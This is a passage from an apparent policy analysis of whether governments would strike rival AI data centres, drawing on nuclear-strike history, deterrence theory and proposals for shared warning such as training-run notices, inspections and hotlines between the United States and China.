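Unlike Iraq after 1981, Iran has not visibly expanded its nuclear programme since it was bombed. Grossi said in October that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is some evidence that the strikes have held the programme back. But outsiders missed most of Iraq's secret programme for nearly ten years, even while inspectors were visiting. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that driving a programme underground can give the attacker a false sense of security. Iran's attackers went back to war after eight months, which suggests they did not feel secure for long.

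### Strikes that governments decided against

In the early 1960s American officials feared that China would soon have a nuclear bomb, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. Fuhrmann, relying on the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, says the options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using small nuclear weapons against the Chinese plants. The Americans knew roughly how long they had to act. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the following month.

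The 1994 crisis with North Korea came closer to war. The IAEA had found irregularities in North Korea's nuclear accounts and asked for special inspections, and North Korea had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In spring 1994 it began to unload fuel that held enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later wrote that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and Reiter quotes General Gary Luck as saying, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." An agreement between the two governments froze the programme for some years, but North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

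In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites at about the same time. The episode may be the nearest precedent for a crisis between two rivals with exposed sites. Neither country attacked, and in 1988 they signed an agreement not to strike each other's nuclear facilities.

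Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. China had nuclear weapons by then. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the Americans did not take up the idea.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested these impressions statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. Sarah Kreps also argued for reaching AGI quickly, in the chapter discussed earlier. The two scholars collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and looked for what distinguished those cases from the rest.

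Attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past violence was nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' calculation with the original data and got the same figure. This rules out an arithmetic error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

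Their most surprising result, reported in the working paper that preceded the article (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), is that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter states from attacking. If that is right, making attacks easier matters less than critics of exposure believe, because governments that feel threatened enough will attack even when doing so is difficult or risky.

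Fuhrmann's account of the cases does not quite fit this. He explains American restraint towards China and North Korea partly by the expected military consequences, and India's restraint partly by the fear of condemnation. The two may be reconcilable because the data cover strikes that governments considered as well as strikes they made. The level of threat may determine whether leaders consider an attack, while the expected consequences help determine whether they order it. Crisis stability depends on the decision to order a strike, so the statistics support exposure less strongly than they first appear to.

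The United States and China fit the pattern fairly well, since they fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge and China is autocratic. Every country whose nuclear facilities Fuhrmann records as bombed was undemocratic, which suggests that Chinese AI sites would be in more danger than American ones. But American planners should take little comfort from this, because Egypt planned to attack nuclear facilities in Israel and Pakistan considered attacking those in India, both democracies.

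### Whether attackers were racing a deadline

Closing-window theory predicts that a government will attack shortly before its chance to do so disappears. Several of these governments could see such a moment coming.

| Case | What was about to change | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and Osirak, 1981 | The reactor would start up, making a strike dangerous to civilians | Attacked |
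| Israel and al-Kibar, 2007 | The same | Attacked |
| United States and China, 1964 | China would test its first bomb | Let the test happen |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | North Korea would remove fuel containing plutonium | Prepared to attack, then negotiated |
| Israel and Fordow, 2012 | The plant would be too well protected for Israel to destroy alone | Waited |

Israel faced a deadline at Osirak and al-Kibar because it would soon lose the chance to attack with limited consequences, not because a bomb was imminent. Fuhrmann says that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building one, and even Israel estimated that Osirak would need more than seven months to make enough plutonium. The end of a training run could set the same kind of deadline, even if the model could do no harm for another year.

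Neither raid was decided in a panic, however. Iraq began negotiating for the reactor in about 1974, so Israel had more than six years to watch, try sabotage and plan. A government worried about a four-month training run would have to do all of this much faster, with less chance to discover that it was wrong.

Fordow directly tests the claim that building a bunker forces a rival to strike before the bunker is finished. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that nobody could "afford to wait much longer". Israel then waited 13 years to attack. The Americans, who could still hit the site, urged patience, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. A government with no stronger ally to rely on might not have waited. Still, Fordow is evidence against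 the idea that hardening always brings on an early attack, and it supports the RAND researchers who would let states protect their sites.

The United States decided not to strike in 1964 and 1994 because it feared a large war, even though officials thought the danger was grave. The two successful Israeli raids had few bad consequences for Israel. These cases are few, and Iran in 2025 is an exception, since Israel attacked a country it knew could hit back. But an exposed data centre, far from any city and with few people inside, would resemble Osirak more than North Korea.

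### Where the comparison breaks down

None of the countries whose nuclear facilities Israel or the United States bombed could do the same in return. Iraq and Syria could not have destroyed Dimona, and Iran's missiles in June 2025 did not stop Israel's nuclear programme. The United States and China, by contrast, could each disable the other's largest AI sites. Of the two pairs of rivals that could strike each other's nuclear facilities, Iran and Iraq did so and India and Pakistan did not. India and Pakistan are the better guide to a crisis, because Iran and Iraq were already at war.

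None of the bombed countries had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made plans for such an attack on China in 1969 even though China had nuclear weapons, but did not carry them out.

The record also leaves out many cases of restraint. A bombed reactor is hard to hide, but a plan that a cabinet rejected may stay in a closed archive for decades. Fuhrmann describes six cases in which a government seriously considered attacking a country without nuclear weapons, or one whose arsenal was still in doubt, and did not. He also describes two surprise raids in peacetime, so attacks make up a quarter of the total. If historians found ten more rejected plans, the share would fall to a ninth. Such discoveries would strengthen the case for exposure by showing that governments resist tempting targets more often than the famous cases suggest.

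A list of crises also leaves out the many facilities that nobody thought of attacking. Japan and the Netherlands both enrich uranium in above-ground plants that the IAEA inspects. This exposure has done them no harm, but neither country has a rival that expects it to use the uranium against them. The IAEA inspected Osirak and Natanz too, but that was not enough to reassure Israel. Fuhrmann thinks a long rivalry makes governments assume the worst even about an inspected site, and the AI sites that an agreement would cover belong to two long-standing rivals.

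## Whether nuclear weapons would restrain a strike on AI sites

Fear of a large war helped deter the United States from attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, even before China had a bomb. The two governments most likely to sign an exposure agreement can now destroy each other's cities. An unprotected data centre may be easy to hit, but an attacker has to consider how a nuclear-armed owner would respond.

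### What exposure makes cheaper

A government planning a strike expects two kinds of loss. The first is what it loses through the attack itself, in weapons, effort and diplomatic damage. The second is the chance that the victim's response leads to nuclear war, multiplied by how bad that war would be. An agreement to leave AI sites exposed reduces the first kind of loss but may leave the second unchanged.

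An earlier example left out nuclear war. In it, a government would lose 100 if its rival's dash succeeded. A strike on a protected site worked half the time and brought a loss of 30, while a strike on an exposed site worked nine times in ten and brought a loss of 15. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000, a hundred times as bad as losing the race. The table shows how sure the government has to be that the dash will succeed before a strike is worthwhile.

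| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | Protected site | Exposed site |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 60% | Above 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Above 80% | Above 28% |
| 1 in 200 | Never worthwhile | Above 72% |
| 1 in 100 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

A one-in-100 risk of nuclear war would deter the government from attacking even an exposed site. At one in 200, it would still never attack a protected site, but it would attack an exposed one if it felt fairly sure about the dash. No intelligence agency could tell these two risks apart, so leaders would be guessing. Their decision would also depend on how much worse they thought nuclear war was than losing the race. If they thought it only ten times as bad, a one-in-100 risk would deter them no more than a one-in-1,000 risk does in the table.

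Leaving AI sites exposed could also reduce the risk of nuclear use. An attacker can disable a surface site with a few conventional missiles, but might consider a nuclear weapon against a deep bunker. If the site is far from any city, a strike would kill few people.

Some dangers would remain. A radar operator cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. If the data centre also ran military systems, its owner might think the strike was the start of a wider attack. The two governments could promise to keep military command systems out of exposed sites, but neither could easily check that the other had done so.

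China has said since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. The American government has made no such promise, and in 2018 it said that it might answer a grave non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Under these declared policies, American data centres have more nuclear protection than Chinese ones, but either government would find it hard to convince a rival that it would risk its own cities to avenge an attack on a data centre.

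### Why a nuclear power has less to fear from a rival's AI

Nuclear weapons might also restrain a strike by removing the reason for it. Fearon, who described the commitment problem, makes this argument in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very hard for any great power to invade and depose its government. Fearon thinks AGI would leave this largely unchanged.

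Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner, and Fearon's chapter contains an answer to each.

| Power that AGI might give | Fearon's answer |
|---|---|
| Military and cyber attacks that no other state can resist | A strike on all of a rival's nuclear weapons needs thousands of steps to go right, and the rival can add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks |
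| A complete defence against nuclear attack | Rivals can overwhelm missile defences or find ways to deliver bombs without missiles |
| Explosive economic growth | Wealth no longer lets a state conquer a nuclear power |
| Control over what people in other countries believe | Division and distrust are more likely than obedience, and nobody could do much about a power that really had such control |

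A small calculation illustrates the first answer. Suppose a disarming strike has 1,000 steps, each works 99.9 per cent of the time, and one failure leaves the victim with a usable weapon. The strike would fully succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker would have spare missiles and second chances, so its real odds might be better. Fearon adds that the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation and so could not know its odds, however clever its AI was.

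If he is right, a government that falls behind in AI still keeps its independence and has much less reason to bomb anyone's data centre. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies similar reasoning to the United States and concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, partly because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure.

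Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Each side's stakes therefore matter at least as much as its military strength. A strike on a data centre could start such an auction, and the attacker would struggle to predict which side would accept more risk. A government in the middle of a dash may think its country's whole future depends on the project, and its rival may think the same about stopping it.

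Fearon's argument covers only conquest and coercion over vital interests. He accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that AI might weaken nuclear forces as they are now deployed. States would respond by making those forces safer, but the adjustment could be dangerous, and fear of a first strike could grow if an intense crisis came before they had finished.

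A government might therefore still want to stop a rival's AI project for reasons short of national survival, though such reasons would seldom justify risking nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are better at reassuring a lagging state that nobody can conquer it than at protecting a data centre, because they protect the data centre only if its owner would risk nuclear war over it. Fearon's argument for restraint is therefore strongest as an argument that nuclear weapons weaken a lagging state's motive to strike.

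### What leaders would have to believe

Fearon's view would not reassure leaders who do not share it. Jim Mitre and colleagues, who edited the same volume, write that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if a disarming strike were technically infeasible. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

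Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite mistake. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine such people going to war with a nuclear power to stop activity that looks harmless. But leaders have begun to talk about superintelligence as a prize. In November 2026, a month after the paper, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

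The fullest study of how beliefs could lead to an attack comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables:

- what shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
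- what those actions would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, which includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands

The first variable is how fast AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. If AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance, the pressure to attack rises. They find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

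Leaving AI sites exposed by agreement directly moves the second and third variables in the direction that Burdette and Demelash consider dangerous, because it makes an attack more effective and reduces the attacker's losses. According to Import AI, they recommend making data centres dispersed, hardened and redundant instead, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable places. An agreement could improve the other two variables, for example if inspections persuaded each side that its rival was not about to leap ahead.

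Before striking, even frightened leaders would need to believe that force could prevent a disastrous shift in power without starting a general war that might be just as disastrous. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed this might "roll the iron dice". In the table, their belief would be that the nuclear risk is close to the top row. An agreement that described strikes on AI sites as limited and tolerable would encourage that belief, whether or not it was true.

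Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Both findings are informed judgements from reasoning through three scenarios rather than measurements.

The second conclusion is awkward for agreed exposure, whose supporters mostly imagine a lagging state disabling the leader's site. A leader that already had AGI could have copied its weights elsewhere, while its rival's unfinished project would still depend on one large site. The same promise from both states would then leave the rival's project open to attack but not the leader's weights. The rival would be weaker in most other respects, and nuclear weapons might be its best remaining protection.

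Games offer some evidence of how officials might react. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players were told that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the government for help after crossing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI. The players stressed that the government needed to understand advanced AI at home and abroad and work out how to cooperate with the companies. This offers some reassurance about the risk of a reflexive strike, although players risk nothing and may be calmer than a president would be.

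### A proposal to plan for strikes, and the reply from China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI exists or is imminent. It is less alarming than its press coverage suggests. It argues that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

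None of the nine recommendations in its summary calls for a strike. One calls for a simulated crisis to help Washington decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. Others call for preparations to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first, and for diplomatic channels with China on AGI.

Journalists focused on the report's passages about what a state that was behind could do. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report as suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and as calling missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. TechRadar presents this as advice to escalate rapidly if cyberattacks fail, but the passages it quotes only rank the options by risk. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg (2026) adds the report's warning that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.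 Dir.bg also says the report does not consider how China would probably respond to bombing, and the chance of nuclear war depends mainly on that response.

Stokes said at an online event the following week that he wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to policy.

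Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted only the end of that remark and treated it as an admission that Stokes had wanted to influence policy from the start. Its editorial called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also accused the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike", though the accurate word is "preventive". The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) said the proposal used a technology that did not yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian sites, and would turn technological competition directly into a hot war.

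The editorial reminded readers that both countries are nuclear powers and said that the meaning of a strike "needs no elaboration". That is a hint rather than a nuclear threat, and a newspaper does not set nuclear policy. But a vague warning can deter, because an attacker has to allow for the worst. The reaction also suggests that Beijing's position would have to change a great deal before it signed an agreement under which a foreign strike on a Chinese data centre might sometimes be acceptable. Neither article showed signs of the softening that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

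Brundage distinguishes threatening force against a state that has broken well-defined safety standards from striking out of fear because no standards exist. He imagines a group of complying states making such a threat in extreme cases, after trade measures and other penalties. This distinction might help, but in an agreement between only two powers, the attacker would decide for itself whether the other had broken the standards, and the victim would have little reason to accept that judgment.

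### Attacks beneath the nuclear threshold

Nuclear deterrence may prevent large attacks but still allow small ones. Political scientists call this the *stability–instability paradox*, usually traced to Glenn Snyder in the 1960s. If two states are both confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using limited force. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles at each other's air bases during a four-day conflict. Conversely, in Trager's model, fear of a nuclear first strike makes conventional war less likely.

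Mueller sorts attacks on AI projects by how destructive and outrageous they are, and by how clearly the victim can tell who was responsible. A missile strike on a data centre in Indiana would score high on both, so nuclear weapons might well deter it. A cyberattack that spoiled a training run could score low on both. Dir.bg reports that Stokes thinks states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal practice below the threshold of war.

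In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) examines why publicly known cyber operations have mostly had only tactical effects. He thinks the greatest limit has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to ease. Attackers may therefore be able to do more damage without firing a weapon. But if a cyberattack shut a country's main AI site for months, that country might no longer treat it as ordinary espionage.

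An agreement not to bury or fortify AI sites would make them easier to hit with missiles but would do little to help hackers. The attacks that nuclear weapons deter best would thus become easier, while the others would stay about as hard as before. A government that feared nuclear war would probably still choose a covert attack, as it would have without the agreement. If the two sides also promised to remain open to cyberattack, so that missiles did not become the only way to stop a dash, limited and deniable attacks would become both the safest option and an easy one.

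Supporters of MAIM want sabotage to take this form, but many small risks add up. Suppose each covert attack delays a rival by one month and carries a one in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war. A government that wanted an 18-month delay would need 18 attacks, with a combined risk of about 1.8 per cent. In the table, a risk of 1 per cent was enough to rule out a strike even on an exposed site. Officials who approved the attacks one at a time would consider only a one in 1,000 risk each time.

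Fearon thinks hidden intrusions might be a mild force for peace in a crisis, because if each side suspects that the other has penetrated its military networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. However, a government that found an intruder in its largest data centre during a crisis could not be sure that the intruder was not also in its nuclear command network, and it might prepare to use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. Fearon recommends separating nuclear command systems much more rigorously from outside networks. Each government could do this on its own, with or without an agreement to leave its data centres exposed.

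## Shared warning in place of unilateral strikes

A government that finds an intruder in its largest data centre cannot be sure whether an attack is starting or a spy is trying to copy a model. If it sees a rival fill a new site with chips, it cannot be sure whether the rival is rushing to build more capable AI or running an ordinary cloud business. *Shared warning* is information about AI projects that rivals agree to give each other so that neither acts on guesses. Supporters of exposure and supporters of protection could both welcome it, because both fear strikes that begin with a mistake. But a frightened government wants to know how close its rival is to a decisive lead, and the rival may have no reliable way to tell it.

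### What chips and buildings do not reveal

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold described this difficulty in AI Frontiers in August 2025. Supporters of MAIM expect governments to follow each other's progress mainly by watching compute, chips and data centres. Arnold replies that progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and learning more from less data, which satellites cannot detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American companies do on their best models, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

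Arnold worries that a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new design until it was too late to respond. He adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow, and that at least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some at several sites. A government that wants to avoid sabotage also has reason to spread false information that makes its projects look weaker than they are.

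Spying can make matters worse, because the access that lets a government judge a rival's progress also lets it steal the rival's methods. A company that discovers a foreign agent among its researchers cannot tell whether the agent came to check for a dash or to help their own government start one.

Arnold's objection is strongest against claims to infer a model's abilities from the size of a building, and weaker against using building size to identify where a dash could be happening. As long as the most capable models need very large sites for months at a time, a government that can see all the large sites knows the possible locations, even if it does not know whether a dash is under way.

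### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose that one in every 100 projects a government watches is a dash. Its analysts flag 90 per cent of dashes, but also 5 per cent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag nine of the ten dashes and about 50 of the 990 ordinary projects. Only about 15 per cent of their alarms would be right, even though they judge most projects correctly. This is because ordinary projects are so much more common than dashes.

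A second check changes this a great deal if it is equally good and independent of the first.

| What the government has learned | Chance that the project is a dash |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| One alarm | 15% |
| One alarm, then a second check that finds nothing | 2% |
| Two independent alarms | 77% |
| Two alarms, when the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 25% |
| One alarm during a crisis, when leaders already put the chance at 10% | 67% |

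Even if every dash would succeed, the probability of a dash after a single alarm falls just short of the 17 per cent that, in the earlier example, justified striking an exposed site when there was no risk of nuclear war. It would pass the 10 per cent threshold that applied once the political loss from a strike had shrunk. After two independent alarms, it would pass even the 72 per cent threshold that applied when a strike carried a one in 200 risk of nuclear war.

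Independent evidence of a dash is hard to gather from outside. A company expanding its ordinary business would both enlarge its power supply, which shows up in satellite pictures, and buy more chips, so those two signs are not independent. Waiting for two alarms also raises the number of missed dashes from ten to 19 in every 100.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a crisis. The analysts are as accurate as before, but leaders who already suspect their rival conclude that the same alarm is probably true. The alarm then gives them a reason to strike, even if their suspicion is unfounded.

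Nuclear commanders have had a good way to check a warning of attack without their rival's help. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers looked directly at the satellite and radar readings, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. A government worried about a rival's AI training run has no comparable instrument, so the best check on its suspicions would have to come from the rival.

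### What each arrangement would tell the other side

Strategists have proposed several ways to provide such a check. They differ in what a government would learn and how early.

| Arrangement | What a government would learn | When it would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | The size, place and expected dates of a rival's run | Weeks before the run starts |
| Inspectors or monitoring devices on site | Whether the owner is using its chips as it declared | During the run, or within days of asking |
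| Agreed red lines | Which acts the rival would treat as intolerable | Before any crisis |
| A hotline | The rival's explanation of an event | Minutes or hours after the event |
| A joint off-switch | That training has stopped | Soon after one side demands a pause |
| A pledge not to attack declared sites | Which sites the rival has declared, and that it accepts limits on attacks | Each time the two sides exchange lists |

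### Notice of large runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with lists of chips and could request access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

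This restricts a government less than a limit on what it may build, since both sides could go on developing AI. It could also save time. The government in an earlier example needed three and a half months to notice a dash, decide and act, which would leave only 15 days to spare in a 120-day run. If the rival gave notice 30 days before the run began, the government would save the two months it spent noticing and have 105 days to spare. That assumes the notice is truthful. A state making a dash might declare the run but call it a commercial product, and the government would then have to discover the lie.

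A government might learn more from a missing notice than from one it receives. Suppose that half of all dashes go undeclared, but only one ordinary run in 20 does, through carelessness. A single alarm would then be right about 65 per cent of the time for an undeclared run and about 9 per cent of the time for a declared one.

Daley recognizes that a leading state may refuse to join. If its lead is likely to be temporary, both sides gain from avoiding surprises. If it expects its lead to become permanent, it has no reason to join, because warning would give its rival a chance to respond. The states most willing to give notice are therefore those that expect to gain least from a sudden push ahead. Notice could still prevent a strike between two such states that had misjudged each other, but it would be a poor remedy when both rivals believe the winner will take everything.

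Other countries would also have to cooperate, because a company could rent chips from a cloud provider abroad. Because a notice covers only computation, a project like DeepSeek's could advance a long way without crossing the limit.

### Inspectors and monitoring devices

Inspections can catch a false declaration, but governments have quarrelled over them for decades. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each side was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

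The same question would arise for AI sites. Suppose the United States watches 50 large sites in China, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm in a given year. Three inspections a year would be too few to check every alarm in about one year out of four, while seven would be too few in less than one year out of 100. Once the inspections ran out, American officials would have to guess whether any further alarm was real. China might still prefer three, because each visit would give foreigners another look inside its sites.

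Devices could provide part of the shared warning. Daley describes chips that use cryptography to confirm how their owner has used them without disclosing the details of the training. For example, a government might learn that a site had spent the month serving customers, but not how the company builds its models. Such devices would help only if both sides trusted the hardware and had a complete list of the chips.

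Daley mainly warns that every gain in assurance may reveal something of strategic value. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance can also show an enemy where to attack. If inspectors see less, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records would not end the dispute over access, because they would also let a rival infer more from whatever it received.

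### Red lines, a joint off-switch and a pledge not to attack

In September 2026 American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI. The safeguards would put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Baptista and Chen (2026) write in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it.

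These red lines govern what states do with AI and would not define when a training run had become a dash. Arnold also wants clear thresholds for acting on training runs, but his own argument makes them hard to write. Governments care about the rule "No project may approach superintelligence", but nobody outside the project could apply it. Outsiders could check compliance with "No undeclared run above a certain size", though a project with better algorithms could approach superintelligence without breaking that rule. The second rule is still more useful in a crisis, because the two governments could argue about facts. A breach should lead to an inspection rather than directly to an attack, since a large undeclared run may be a clerical failure.

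A joint off switch would let governments stop training without destroying anything. Barnett and Scher favour building the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, which they call an off switch. A version for two rivals could require both to pause their largest training runs when either demanded it. Having to pause its own runs would discourage each side from making nuisance demands. If only the accused project had to stop, a side that fell behind could use the switch to stall its rival. A state rushing to get ahead would refuse to pause if the switch required both sides' consent.

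A pause would also ease the pressure in a run's last weeks. If a government demanded a two-week pause on day 119 of a 120-day run, then on day 133 it would have two more weeks of evidence and the same chance to disable the project as before. This would work only if the owner could not quietly finish the run elsewhere with a copy of the partly trained model. Companies would also have to secure the switch against hackers.

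A pledge not to attack declared sites could be compatible with agreed exposure, even though exposure depends on the possibility of attack, if the pledge protected only sites open to inspection. A state would then gain safety by declaring a site and lose it by hiding one or turning inspectors away. But a state might accept inspectors for three months and expel them in the fourth. The pledge would need to limit consultation after an expulsion to less time than the owner would need to finish its project.

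### What earlier warning agreements achieved

The first large attempt to negotiate against surprise attack failed completely. Experts from ten countries in the two Cold War alliances met in Geneva on 10 November 1958. In August, the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had prepared the American side for "discussions (not negotiations)", with a report meant as a basis for further study, but the chief Soviet delegate, Vassily Kuznetsov, wanted something else. A Moscow radio broadcast, in a transcript from the files of the CIA (1958), set out the Soviet position that measures against surprise attack were useless without steps towards disarmament.

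The two sides never agreed on an agenda, and they adjourned on 18 December without a date to resume. The West had wanted control posts on Soviet soil. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (*Conference at Geneva*, 1958). The Soviet Union could hide much more than the United States, so it had more to lose from observers.

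Governments came back to the idea with narrower aims. In Stockholm in 1986, 35 states in Europe and North America agreed to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises and to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had offered in 1963. The agreement came 28 years after the Geneva conference, at a time when a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations.

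The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war required much less. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. Neither had to admit inspectors or limit its weapons. There is no proof that the agreement prevented a war, but it established that a government should tell its rival when it sees something alarming.

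An AI version of that rule would be valuable and easy to adopt. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason may suspect sabotage, and its government could raise that suspicion with the rival government before retaliating. The rival could deny involvement, perhaps falsely, but the two governments would be discussing a specific failure, and the accused could offer evidence about who else might have caused it.

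Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model for an AI channel. Washington and Moscow agreed to set them up in 1987, and they still operate day and night. They mainly pass routine messages, such as notices of missile launches and of weapons movements under arms treaties. Regular use helps because it shows staff at both ends that the link works and what a normal message looks like. Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks Presidents Trump and Xi could follow the model if they avoid its limitations.

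Two episodes show some of those limits. In 2013 the two governments extended the link to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia denied responsibility. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty and stopped sending the notices the treaty required over the link, although it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches.

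The closest precedent for a pledge about declared sites is the 1988 non-attack agreement between India and Pakistan, under which they exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January. The exchanges began in 1992 and have continued through every crisis between the two countries, including the fighting at Kargil in 1999 and the missile exchanges of May 2025. They have continued even though neither country can inspect the other's sites and each has reason to suspect that the other's list is incomplete.

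That is encouraging, but India and Pakistan give up little by keeping the pledge. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border, so both have a reason to leave reactors alone. Neither expects a facility on the list to put the other permanently ahead, since both already have nuclear weapons. A similar promise would be much harder to keep if it covered an AI site in the middle of a dash.

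### The US–China channel since September 2026

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles the 1971 agreement more than Daley's scheme. Before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the resulting agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and should be judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. Trump had set modest expectations before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*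 (2026).

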